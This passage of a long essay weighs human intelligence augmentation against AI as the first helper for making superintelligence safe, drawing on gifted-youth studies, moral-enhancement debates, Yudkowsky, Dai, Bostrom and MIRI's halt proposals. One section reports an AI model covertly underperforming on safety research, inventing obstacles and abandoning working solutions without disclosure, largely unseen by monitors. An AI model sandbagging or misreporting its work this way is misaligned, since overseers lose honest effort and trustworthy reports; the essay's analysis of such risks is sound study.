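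Yudkowsky and Soares also want the people chosen to have shown altruism before they are augmented, which only adults can do. The *Overview* optimistically estimates that gene editing could raise an adult's intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations. Someone with an IQ of 160 might reach 190 to 205, but nobody can yet deliver so many edits to a living brain. An embryo could in theory gain more, though from a lower start, but it has no record of good behaviour. Its parents would have to judge its character as it grew up, which is easier while a child is too young to lie well.

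TsviBT favours augmentation, but *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) collects reasons to be wary of it, some of which TsviBT rejects as stated. Society might be worse at detecting when very unusual people are mistaken or lying. Such people might become overconfident from always being the cleverest person present, and they might be more capable without being wiser. The essay compares them to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength, which would be disastrous without an adult's self-control.

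TsviBT partly answered this in an earlier essay, arguing that judgement and wisdom are themselves difficult mental tasks, so better thinking should improve them. Very clever people can still deceive themselves, but this is harder when the danger is concrete. People rarely jump off roofs because they believe they can fly, and someone who understands more will find more dangers concrete. This seems plausible for mistakes about facts, but it helps less with someone who fully understands the danger to other people and doesn't care.

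### What became of very able children

Long-term studies of gifted people provide some evidence about the existing range of human intelligence. The largest is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. In *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females*, Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014) followed up 1,037 men and 613 women from this study, about four decades after tests in the 1970s had placed them in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning at age 13. On an IQ scale, the top 1 per cent begins at about 135.

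They had done far better than most people. By middle age, 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university, 2.3 per cent were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4 per cent were lawyers at major firms or organisations. Together they had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles, and obtained 681 patents. The Association for Psychological Science's *Gifted Men and Women Define Success Differently, 40-Year Study Shows* adds that they were highly satisfied with their lives, though men and women tended to define success differently.

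This is good evidence against the idea that unusual ability usually makes people miserable or unstable. It is much weaker evidence about their values. The participants had also won $358 million in grants, but selfish people get grants, tenure and patents too.

A sample of 1,650 could also miss a rare but serious danger. Even if the researchers had examined everyone's character and found nobody dangerous, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate was below about one in 550. That limit is less reassuring for someone who will help to design a superintelligent AI than it would be for a neighbour.

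Larger studies of the same kind would not solve this. The project also follows 320 people who scored in the top one in 10,000 before they were 13, equivalent to an IQ of about 156, but no study can recruit anyone with an IQ of 205. Everyone in these studies also grew up with an unaugmented brain and worked among others of similar ability. A dishonest professor has rivals who can follow her work and may expose her, but the first person well beyond the human range would have no rivals at her own level.

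### Who would design the moral improvement?

If nobody can be sure that clever people will also be good, one response is to try to improve their morals directly. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement is dangerous without moral enhancement. In Harris's account of their reasoning, it is easier to do great harm than equal good, and science gives ever smaller groups the means to kill millions. In a large population, some people will want to. Even one person in a million would amount to about 8,000 people worldwide today. Making people cleverer speeds up science, so it increases this danger until someone finds an effective way to make people morally better. Persson and Savulescu concluded that safe moral enhancements, if ever developed, should be compulsory.

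TsviBT drew the opposite conclusion from the same claim about harm, because good projects are the ones short of ideas. Persson and Savulescu put more weight on how often people have the opportunity to do harm or good. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but very few will get the chance to save as many.

Harris objected that their argument would have people delay cognitive enhancement while they waited for moral enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, extend the objection by arguing that the proposal also threatens the development of moral enhancement. This looks circular, because people need better morals before they can safely become cleverer, but may need to become cleverer to learn how to improve their morals.

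Persson and Savulescu replied to Harris that they had never called for a halt to cognitive enhancement, since finding moral enhancements in time might depend on it. They want both to proceed, with some of the research directed towards morality. This avoids the loop only if small cognitive gains are useful before they become dangerous. Persson and Savulescu admit that finding techniques for moral enhancement will take time, "quite possibly too much time".

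Another version of the loop concerns who would run a moral enhancement programme. Andersson (2014) argues in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work* that if people are too morally deficient to handle modern dangers, any enhancement policy they design will share their defects, and if they are good enough to run the programme properly, they don't need it. Enhancing some people first doesn't help, because the members of the institution supervising that would be deficient too.

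In a comment on the post, Owen Schaefer replied that people can be fallible without being bad. They may usually judge well but occasionally fail catastrophically, and they can use their usual good judgement to guard against those failures. He added that the argument would also rule out ordinary moral education, since the adults who teach children are imperfect too. Andersson accepted this if people really are as bad as the premise supposes, but thought biological methods riskier than teaching, since a person can stop listening to a lecture.

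Another commenter compared a morally weak person to a smoker who wants to give up and uses a nicotine patch. The smoker has already decided to quit and needs help doing it, not a better person to explain what improvement would be. Persson and Savulescu take a similar view of moral enhancement. Harris thinks moral enhancement must largely be cognitive, because prejudices such as racism usually rest on false beliefs that education can correct. Persson and Savulescu reply that knowledge alone isn't enough, because someone can know that racism is wrong and still feel hostile.

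Andersson answers that a committed racist already acts on his judgement and is not weak-willed, so strengthening his moral motivation could make him more dangerous. The loop can therefore be broken for people who know what is right but fail to do it. It is much harder to break when a person's judgement is wrong, because they would use that same judgement to choose the treatment.

There is also little agreement about what the treatment should do. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* warns that increasing empathy may make people kinder to their own group and harsher towards outsiders. Sparrow, in *Better living through chemistry*, complains that some accounts of moral enhancement imply that alcohol can make people more moral. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* found virtually no consensus on any aspect of the subject after more than a decade of debate.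 People planning an augmentation cannot count on a moral treatment to correct value drift, and they would have to check its results with the same unreliable tests.

### Ways to limit the damage

If examiners can't reliably judge Ruth's values, they can still limit the harm from a mistake. The best protection is a treatment that wears off every year unless a panel of unaugmented people renews it, so that stopping doesn't require Ruth's consent. While it is off, she can read her notes from the past year and say whether she still agrees with them. If her decisions horrify her, the panel has a clear warning, but it learns much less if she simply can't follow them any more.

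This would be hard on Ruth, who might see losing her new abilities much as anyone else would see a brain injury. It also wouldn't undo what she has already built or what she has persuaded other people to do, and it wouldn't help with someone whose genes were chosen before birth.

Small steps help the examiners stay close to the person they are examining, but the examiners can miss a gradual change. Suppose they can detect a shift of half a standard deviation in someone's concern for strangers, and each of the eleven steps from 100 to 205 reduces it by 0.2. If they compare each result only with the previous one, they will never notice the decline, even though it will total 2.2 standard deviations. Someone who began with average concern for strangers will end up with less of it than about 98 per cent of people. If the examiners always compare the person with the original records, they will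 notice at the third step. Errors in random directions would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total shift of about 0.7 standard deviations, so the danger is a treatment that shifts concern in the same direction every time.

A project could also augment several people instead of one. If each of five people had an independent 10 per cent chance of serious drift, the chance that all five would drift would be one in 100,000. But the chance that at least one would drift would be 41 per cent, so the larger group is safer only if nobody in it can do anything dangerous without the others' agreement. The risks also have to be independent, which they aren't if all five have the same flawed operation. Using different methods on people from different backgrounds would be better, although developing several methods would cost far more than repeating one.

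People at Ruth's level could follow her reasoning and would be more likely than ordinary examiners to catch her lying. TsviBT worries that the first large group of augmented people might form a close community, make the same mistakes and check one another less. They might also persuade everyone else to trust them. To discourage this, a project could put them in competing teams, reward them for finding faults in one another's work, and have them explain those faults to ordinary people who make the final decision. Courts do something similar with expert witnesses. A jury that can't follow the chemistry can still learn a lot from a rival chemist who gains by exposing a mistake, unless the two chemists have colluded.

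## Whether AI can be the first helper

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that such a machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The machine might not know how people could control it, or it might know and not tell them. It might also give bad advice that nobody could tell from good advice. Unaugmented people would have to make it docile without its help. Vinge thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

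Muehlhauser (2012) reports in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that Good had been thinking about machines that design better machines since at least 1959. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had human form for only about the last million, so he expected the remaining steps to be mostly a matter of expense. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it for a better design. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

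Good also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. The main hope for an explosion in science would then be "specially bred men and women", and the ceiling might last only until those geniuses attacked the problem. He therefore thought either kind of helper might come first and produce the other, though he thought it more likely that there was no ceiling. His proposed safeguard was a single machine controlled by the United Nations. He joked that people would follow its suggestions if they were sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes", but impressive boxes would be just as effective at getting people to follow bad suggestions.

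### Why the Singularity Institute put AI first

When he wrote *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky wanted to start with neurosurgery. By the time of *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he preferred a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than people but can repeatedly redesign itself. He wanted it finished by 2010, and ideally by 2005, because he feared that armies would soon have nanotechnology capable of wiping out humanity. Like Engelbart, he proposed to begin by helping programmers, first with an intelligent debugger, because he thought AI would be naturally suited to working on source code. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, started work in July 2000.

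In November 2001, a mailing list member wrote that people could start engineering smarter humans "right after lunch", because the technology already existed. Yudkowsky replied in *Intelligence enhancement* (2001) that being able to change DNA, like being able to change ones and zeroes, doesn't mean knowing which changes produce intelligence. A programmer can also test a change at once, while a genetic engineer would have to wait 14 years and break the law. A child edited that winter would have been ready for testing in late 2015, and a child from the next round in 2029.

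His own best guess for augmentation was to implant electrode grids in two adults and synchronise them, on the off-chance that the two brains would learn to understand each other's signals. If that worked, researchers could try linking 64 people. He thought uploading belonged after the Singularity, and argued in another message that machine intelligences might manage it even if humans found it too hard.

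A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) quotes him as writing on 9 December 2002 that he would gladly give all his old ideas for human enhancement to anyone who could provide at least $100 million a year to get started and solve the legal problems with the Food and Drug Administration. But he added that humanity wasn't paying enough attention to support such projects, and that computers were getting faster all the time.

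These are reasons to expect AI to arrive sooner, but they don't show that it would be a safer helper. A few programmers could begin work on AI with little money and nobody's permission, which was attractive to a small institute, but careless programmers could do the same. The argument about money is also out of date. With 5,300 employees, Anthropic alone almost certainly now spends many times $100 million a year on salaries.

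In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose actions benefit people and don't harm them. He ruled out any method that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such methods would eventually fail. Ideally, the AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

He illustrated this with a planet where two parties both want to prevent accidents but disagree about which side of the road is safer to drive on. If programmers from the mistaken party build an AI to control traffic and tell it to prevent accidents, it can discover their mistake and direct cars to the other side. Similarly, people might ask a Friendly AI for a brain operation that would make them miserable, and it would suggest a better one. This removes part of the regress, because the makers don't have to know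 the answers. They still have to give the AI the right aim, which would be much harder to specify for a change to someone's mind than for traffic.

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that if people survived their first encounter with smarter-than-human intelligence, they could ask it for help with later ones. He thought the first encounter would involve AI, partly because of the computing power that brain emulation needs. He saw safety advantages in both AI and human augmentation. A kind human already has the moral complexity that an AI's designers would have to supply, but the brain did not evolve with safety margins for upgrades, which AI designers could include from the start. An augmented person who went insane might also be creative enough to build a dangerous AI.

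Yudkowsky said that he had no strong confidence that Friendly AI was easier or safer than augmentation, and that he might switch jobs if someone found a good enough way to augment people. He argued for continuing his work because waiting could be fatal if AI turned out to be easier than augmentation. If augmentation was much easier, working on Friendly AI in the meantime would do no harm. This argument is a convincing reason to study AI safety but a less convincing reason to build AI first, and Yudkowsky has since reversed his preferred order.

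### The makers have the surgeon's problem

The regress premise applies to AI because unaugmented people have to make the helper. AI developers adjust billions of numbers until a model scores well, and then test it to find out what they have made. They don't write its aims into it directly. If a surgeon can't predict how an operation will affect a patient's values, it is not obvious that a developer can predict how another month of training will affect a model's.

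Developers do have some advantages. They can keep the earlier version, run thousands of tests overnight and discard a model that fails. A reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* asked why developers couldn't simply go back to a saved version whenever something went wrong. They can if they notice the problem in time, but restoring the old version won't undo anything the new one has done outside the laboratory or make people forget advice they have already followed.

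In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky was more hopeful about AI's makers than the regress premise allows. He pointed out that Lord Kelvin had called the workings of living matter "infinitely beyond" scientific inquiry, and that biologists later explained much of it. He thought fallible people could build Friendly AI too, but only once intelligence was no longer a mystery and they could apply an exact art. AI companies have built very capable models without meeting that condition. His argument gives some reason to think that unaugmented people could make a safe helper, but little reason to trust the ones they have made so far.

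Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, commented on the same post that he expected making AI friendly to take longer than making the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, answered that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome faster. Both points seem right to developers who copy others as well as to pioneers. Together they describe the late version of the bootstrapping problem, in which a safe helper is possible but an unsafe one arrives first.

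### A helper that knows only one subject

A narrow AI might know a great deal about biology without being able to plan an escape or mislead anyone. A single helper like this would refute the regress premise if it was useful enough.

DeepMind's AlphaFold is a good precedent for using AI as the first helper. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter describes a very fast superintelligent AI that solves protein folding, has custom proteins delivered by courier and obtains nanotechnology in about a week. In 2020, AlphaFold largely solved a central part of the protein folding problem by predicting the shapes of proteins, and it could do nothing else. Biologists got the answers without having to trust the program's motives, because it had essentially none.

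AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 proteins whose shapes laboratories had already measured. A program that predicts the effects of changing a brain would need a similar collection of records showing how such changes affected each person's thinking and values. Researchers could collect such records for existing drugs and common genetic variants. They have no examples of an IQ of 205, so the program would have to extrapolate, as a polygenic score does after several rounds of selection.

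A narrow helper therefore looks most useful for early steps. It can trace neurons in microscope images, as software already does, or pick out the drug combinations most likely to be dangerous. These jobs could make modest augmentation safer and brain emulation cheaper. Neither requires building a mind smarter than its makers, so the regress premise is false for them.

People might instead restrict a general AI to answering questions about biology. That makes it easier to supervise, but not narrow. If it designs a gene therapy that doctors give to a thousand people, its answer has changed a thousand brains. The doctors are safer asking for predictions they can test than for a treatment whose design they don't understand.

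Yudkowsky also objected that AIs which stay below a fixed level of ability make no difference in the end if they can't stop someone from building an AI without that limit. This is a good reason not to count on a narrow helper as a defence against other AIs. The helper could still make an augmentation safer, though someone might build an AI without the limit before the augmented people are ready.

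### Checking a proof and checking a plan

People could also use a helper they don't trust, as long as they can check its work. In Ashby's terms, the helper would supply the possibilities and the checker would be the sieve.

Mathematics now has a very clear example. Multiplying two tables of numbers, or matrices, with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps by the school method. Decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For *n* = 1,000, the exponents alone give a billion steps for the school method, about 13 million for the previous record and 5.6 million for the new one. (The true numbers also depend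 on constant factors, which can be very large.)

Many mathematicians had expected a different answer, but they can accept this one without trusting the AI. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant, but that is much easier than finding the proof.

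The first half of the result is a faster method, which OpenAI published in October and outside researchers have re-proved. The second half is that no method can be faster still. Examples can't establish this, however many there are, because it covers methods that nobody has thought of. Nor can they establish that an augmentation is safe, because that claim covers harms that nobody has thought of. A proof can settle the claim about matrices, but nobody knows how to state formally that Ruth will keep her values except where she has learned better, so there is nothing for Lean to check.

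Researchers would have to rely on trials for much of the checking of a brain change, but they could test the helper instead of every treatment. Suppose an AI predicts how each of 561 pairs of drugs will affect people's thinking. Researchers choose 20 pairs at random, test each on 120 volunteers, and find that all 20 predictions were right. This takes 2,400 volunteers, while testing every pair would take more than 67,000. The researchers could then be 95 per cent confident that the AI was wrong about fewer than 14 per cent of pairs, which still allows about 75 mistakes among the untested pairs. They could use the AI to decide which pairs to avoid, but they should not give people an untested pair based only on its prediction. The trials would also miss any harm that researchers didn't measure.

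An alignment plan is harder to check. Engineers can test parts of it, for instance by planting bad behaviour to see whether the monitoring software detects it. But the plan's main claim is about an AI more capable than any they can test, so they would have to judge that claim largely by argument.

The quality of the checker determines how much they have to trust the helper. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 plans, and reviewers accept 90 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the flawed ones:

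| Sound plans among the 1,000 | Sound plans accepted | Flawed plans accepted | Share of accepted plans that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 100 | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | 198 | 4% |

If the checker never accepted a flawed plan, the last column would always be 100 per cent, even if the AI were trying to deceive everyone. With these reviewers, the figure depends mostly on how often the AI proposes a sound plan. More reviewers would help if they made different mistakes, but a plan written to persuade one expert may well persuade the rest.

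### How far people could trust AI researchers in 2026

OpenAI found that its own model, GPT-6 Astra, gave unreliable help with safety research. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles during this research. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (2026) compared the model's performance on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the tasks were described as capabilities research and about 10 per cent when they were described as safety research, and it did not tell anyone that it was doing worse.

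OpenAI could see the gap because it had a comparison. A team that only does safety research would see only the 10 per cent figure and might conclude that the problems were hard. Even with a comparison, a team would need about 490 independent items under each description for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

The model's poorer work was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. This makes the behaviour less sinister, but it is a particular problem for augmentation, which involves risky experiments on people and animals. A model might also have doubts about those experiments and, without saying so, do a poor job of predicting the side effects.

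An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap. The gap grew in the newer model during reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. This resembles value drift, and it means a team can't assume a new helper is trustworthy just because the last one was. If the same gap held across all research, a given amount of AI labour would also complete 1.6 times as many items on capabilities as on safety, so the helper would bring the deadline closer faster than it helped people prepare.

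Even an AI that makes an honest effort may not do the work well enough. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. A project that chose its helper by benchmark scores could easily pick the worse model.

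The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a serious fault in an AI that has to review research. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Given how quickly AI has improved, models may well meet Epoch's standard soon. That would make them more useful, but it wouldn't show that they were doing their best on every task.

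In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, in which Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

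This offers some reassurance about using those models for modest jobs. It helps little with the regress premise, because METR's reason for considering them safe would not apply to a model that could solve problems beyond the best human researchers. People would need evidence about that model's aims, and METR found such evidence weak even for the July models.

### Raising people and AI together

Cortese proposed amplifying humans between the rounds of an AI's self-improvement, so that the AI would never become a superior helper on which people depended. The AI would design the human upgrades and a test of whether people matched its next version. It would treat their passing the test as a necessary step in its own upgrade. Cortese thought nobody could make a superintelligent AI predictable, because its purpose is to think of things that people can't, and that safety would instead come from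 having no mind far above the others.

This scheme is attractive because each round makes people better at checking the AI's work. Once they had caught up with the AI, they could examine its plans for the next round, much as a full compiler can take over from the crude one used to build it. They could also debate the AI's answers among themselves. But if one AI had designed everyone's augmentation, they might all share the same blind spot, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the AI was right.

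Critics of the Singularity Institute thought it impossible to build a goal that survives repeated self-improvement. Cortese's scheme seems to need such a goal, although he argued that it doesn't. The AI has to keep treating human amplification as necessary in every round, and a version that dropped this requirement could leave people behind before they noticed. The AI also writes the test of equality, so people would have to know whether the test was fair.

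The first round is also a problem, because unaugmented people would have to rely on the AI to design a safe change to their brains, which is the task that made them want a helper. They could start with a very small change and test it in ordinary trials. The scheme would then be a version of taking small steps, with AI doing some of the research.

Cortese recognised that people would find it harder to keep up. An AI can rewrite its own software, while changing a brain also requires a physical method. He thought that changing a brain too quickly might break the continuity between a person's past and future selves, and that this might not matter to an AI. He suggested gradual uploading, in which engineers replace a brain one part at a time with simulated parts that are as easy to change as an AI's. That would solve the problem of speed, but only after people had overcome most of the obstacles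 to brain emulation.

Until then, the AI would have to wait. Suppose it could improve by 10 per cent every three months, while a matching change to humans takes five years to develop and test. A competitor who skipped the human step could complete 20 rounds in that time and have an AI 6.7 times as capable by the same measure. Cortese considered an international law against seed AI and thought it would work less well than laws against other weapons, because anyone who broke it successfully might be too powerful to punish. A rule that every AI must wait for people to catch up has the same problem.

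## What to do first while AI advances

A safe method of augmentation is of little use if AI overtakes people before anyone has been augmented enough to help. In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted to build AI first, partly because he expected it to be ready sooner. Ten years later, people who shared his fears about AI began to argue for augmenting humans first.

### The amplification-first debate

In 2011 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, argued that people seem barely clever enough to build a superintelligent AI of any kind. He thought a safe one would probably require more ability than an unsafe one. There may therefore be a range of ability in which people can build an unsafe AI but not a safe one, and humanity may be in it now.

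Dai thought the risk of building a dangerous AI by accident was greatest among people of intermediate ability, because people of low ability can't build one and people of very high ability would avoid the mistakes. If making AI safe took at least ten people with IQs of 200, he wrote, there would be little point in attempting it before such people existed. He suggested using cloning or embryo selection to produce more people of John von Neumann's ability, and trying to delay all significant AI projects until they grew up. He also thought that if augmentation ended in disaster, human values would at least be more likely to keep some influence over the future.

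He also answered Yudkowsky's claim that working on Friendly AI does no harm if augmentation turns out to be much easier than AI. If dangerous AI is about as hard as augmentation and safe AI is much harder, a project aiming at safe AI would take people and money from augmentation, and its discoveries would help whoever was building dangerous AI. This was a good objection, since OpenAI and Anthropic both started with safety as a stated aim and both have done a great deal to make AI more powerful.

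One reader asked for evidence that people of von Neumann's ability would find safe AI much more achievable. Dai replied that if even they couldn't attempt it without unacceptable risk, they would realise this and look for a less direct route, such as first creating minds more capable than their own. His reply depends on very clever people being able to recognise their own limits.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, was less sure of that. In 2013 he considered the possibility that safe AI needs a large team of people with IQs over 200, while people with IQs between 130 and 170 could build unsafe AI by trial and error, given a few more decades and plenty of computing power. He doubted that safe AI was so hard. He thought people in the lower range could build it in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not racing against unsafe AI. If they failed, he expected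 it to be because they lacked rationality or philosophical skill, and he was not confident that these keep improving with IQ above about 140. For the same reason, he doubted that augmentation would do much to make people see the dangers of AI and respond sensibly.

Another possibility was to keep the technology secret and let only safety researchers use it. Muehlhauser thought this would be extremely hard unless the technique carried something like a 10 per cent chance of cancer, a risk that a few people devoted to safe AI might accept but most AI researchers would not. One reader suggested that MIRI could pay for its employees to have genetically enhanced children, though the children would presumably have to grow up and choose the same career before they could help. Muehlhauser also agreed with Shulman's suggestion that augmentation would make designers' understanding matter more in AI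 development, compared with hardware and accumulated knowledge, but he didn't expect this to change the outcome.

He thought the most important consideration was that powerful augmentation would spread widely and speed up science and the economy. He leaned reluctantly towards the view that slower growth gives people a better chance of building safe AI. He recalled being delighted by a piece of news and then remembering that it was bad according to his own theory.

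Muehlhauser is optimistic about ordinary researchers, but if they need 50 to 150 years without a race, the capacity premise may still be true if it means that they can't succeed in time, even if they could eventually succeed.

### Bostrom on the order of technologies

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. People face a state risk for as long as they stay in a situation, as with the yearly chance of nuclear war. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as creating a superintelligent AI. *Superintelligence 27*, from a reading group on the book, reports that he considered the state risks of the world before AI low compared with the step risk of AI. This favours waiting, as long as people use the time to prepare. If each year of waiting brought a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, a 30-year delay would add about 3 percentage points of risk.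 The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that.

People can't simply choose the order in which technologies arrive, because work on one brings others closer. Faster computers bring AI sooner and let developers rely more on brute force and less on understanding. Research on brain emulation may produce brain-like AI before it produces an emulation.

Even if emulation came first, people would probably face a second transition when someone built AI later. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that introducing emulation carries a 20 per cent risk. If *r* is the risk from AI after emulation, the total risk of taking both steps is

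1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − *r*).

This is below 50 per cent only if *r* is below 37.5 per cent, so the emulations would have to make the arrival of AI considerably safer. Bostrom saw some reasons to expect this. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so AI would be less of a leap, and the smaller gap in ability might make AI easier for them to control. He was still unsure whether the two steps together would be safer than one. He thought emulation was a better choice for people who were pessimistic about solving the control problem and not very worried about brain-like AI.

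The same calculation applies to genetic enhancement. The first step would probably be less risky, because enhanced people couldn't quickly copy themselves, but they too would have to deal with AI.

### Halting AI to give people time

Yudkowsky and Soares now want governments to stop AI development before anyone relies on augmentation. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they consider a scenario in which medical advances made with limited AI let someone make people much smarter than Einstein. They think these people would probably still fail if they had to solve alignment during an arms race. The plan needs many augmented researchers with years or decades to work. Yudkowsky and Soares hope such researchers could work as Einstein did on general relativity, which he reached by thinking hard about slight evidence, long before satellite clocks demonstrated it more obviously.

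This reverses the order Yudkowsky favoured around 2001. He still thinks AI will advance faster than biological enhancement, but he no longer believes that unaugmented people can make AI safe in time, so he wants to stop the AI race instead of trying to win it.

He and Soares call augmentation the most promising of several things to try after a shutdown, and invite people who dislike augmentation to support the shutdown anyway. This may win more support for a shutdown, but it leaves supporters without an agreed way to end it. In *FAQ* (2026), TsviBT answers the objection that AI is coming too soon for genetic methods to help, and compares a pause without a longer-term plan to bailing out a leaking boat without mending the hull.

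MIRI's *Summary* (2026) recommends starting with an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let governments shut down dangerous AI projects. These could take years to set up, and countries could begin before agreeing that a halt is necessary. Governments would monitor advanced chips, restrict the publication of methods that make training much cheaper, and steer important researchers towards safer work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have also drafted a treaty, proposing that the halt last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks.

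MIRI would probably still allow narrow AI for biology and medicine, so a halt need not delay genetic research. A halt could be much worse for brain emulation, which needs very large computers. Restrictions on AI methods might also cover research into how the cortex learns, because people could use the same discoveries to build brain-like AI.

### Smarter people on both sides

TsviBT argues that augmentation would reduce the risk from AI, even if people building dangerous AI could use it too. The argument is a reversal test based on the idea that making people less intelligent wouldn't make humanity safer.

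Dai's hump is the best objection to this. If humanity is on the rising side, slightly less intelligent people would be safer, because they might need another century to build a dangerous AI. Only an increase in intelligence large enough to take people well past the top would help.

*HIA and X-risk part 2*, in which TsviBT collects arguments for the other side, contains a different reply to the reversal test. Societies have adapted to people as they are. Regulators have some idea how to catch people lying, and teachers know roughly how to pass on values. A rapid change could disrupt these arrangements whether it made people more intelligent or less. The present level of intelligence could therefore be safer than a higher or lower one without being ideal in any other way.

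TsviBT's other main argument is that good outcomes require more ideas than bad outcomes do, so extra intelligence should do more for safe AI than for dangerous AI. But extra intelligence may be easier to apply to making AI more powerful. Researchers doing this can run many experiments in parallel and combine the ones that work. Alignment offers fewer informative experiments, and newcomers have to learn why earlier approaches failed before they can contribute much. *HIA and X-risk part 2* concludes that alignment gains mainly from extremely clever people, while AI development also gains from people only somewhat cleverer than average. If so, this is another reason to worry about small increases in intelligence.

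Speeding up alignment research and AI development equally wouldn't be enough. Suppose that alignment needs another 30 years of work and dangerous AI needs ten. If augmentation doubled the speed of both, alignment would take 15 years and dangerous AI five. Alignment would still come too late, and the disaster would come five years sooner. To finish first without a halt, alignment would have to speed up more than three times as much as AI development. With both speeds doubled, a ten-year halt in AI development alone would make the two finish at the same time, after 15 years.

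A real halt would stop some kinds of AI research more easily than others. TsviBT uses "Red" for research that depends on big training runs, and "Blue" for more speculative work on new ideas, which people can often do with ordinary computers. Inspectors could find a large data centre more easily than they could detect Blue research. Augmentation would probably speed up Blue research more than Red, because Blue depends more on ideas. An augmented generation that grew up during a halt could therefore end it early by discovering how to build a dangerous AI without a data centre.

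TsviBT hopes that smarter AI researchers would understand the danger and stop. Their colleagues might also find it harder to dismiss a warning if nearly all the cleverest people agreed with it. But a commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* pointed out that about 11 million people have IQs above 145 on the standard bell curve, and almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. Another commenter pointed out that the number is much lower if the world average is below 100, but even one million would be a lot of people. We can infer little from this about someone with an IQ of 205, but it suggests that moving many people from 130 to 145 would not by itself make them work on the right problem.

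### A child conceived in 2027

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. He had recently expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. He changed his mind because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics, since he thinks much of AI research also consists of well-defined problems that reward persistence and wide knowledge.

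Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will make AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. He sees too little evidence that AIs with a fixed supply of chips could keep improving themselves through many rounds. In terms of the multiplication factor, he doubts that *k* would stay above 1 for long. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent.

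A child conceived in early 2027 will turn 25 in late 2052. On Patel's forecast, AI will match the best experts when the child is about two. On Erdil's median forecast, AI will be able to do everyone's job when the child is about 12. TsviBT concedes in *FAQ* that genetic methods are "almost totally useless" if AI arrives within 15 years.

TsviBT still prefers genetic methods to augmenting adults, because nobody has a clear method for making an adult brain much smarter. Geneticists already have plenty of data, but someone who tries a new treatment on one adult may wait a year for a single result, and developing each new treatment could also take months or years. TsviBT therefore expects adult augmentation to take decades unless it gets a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. For genetic methods, a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that $200 million to $1 billion might make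 strong amplification technically possible in five or ten years, though the children would then have to grow up.

The table shows how long governments would have to hold AI back for each route. It assumes that augmented researchers need ten years to solve alignment, a fairly low reading of "years or decades", and that people whose genes were chosen start work at 25. The ten-year figure for a crash programme on adults is a guess.

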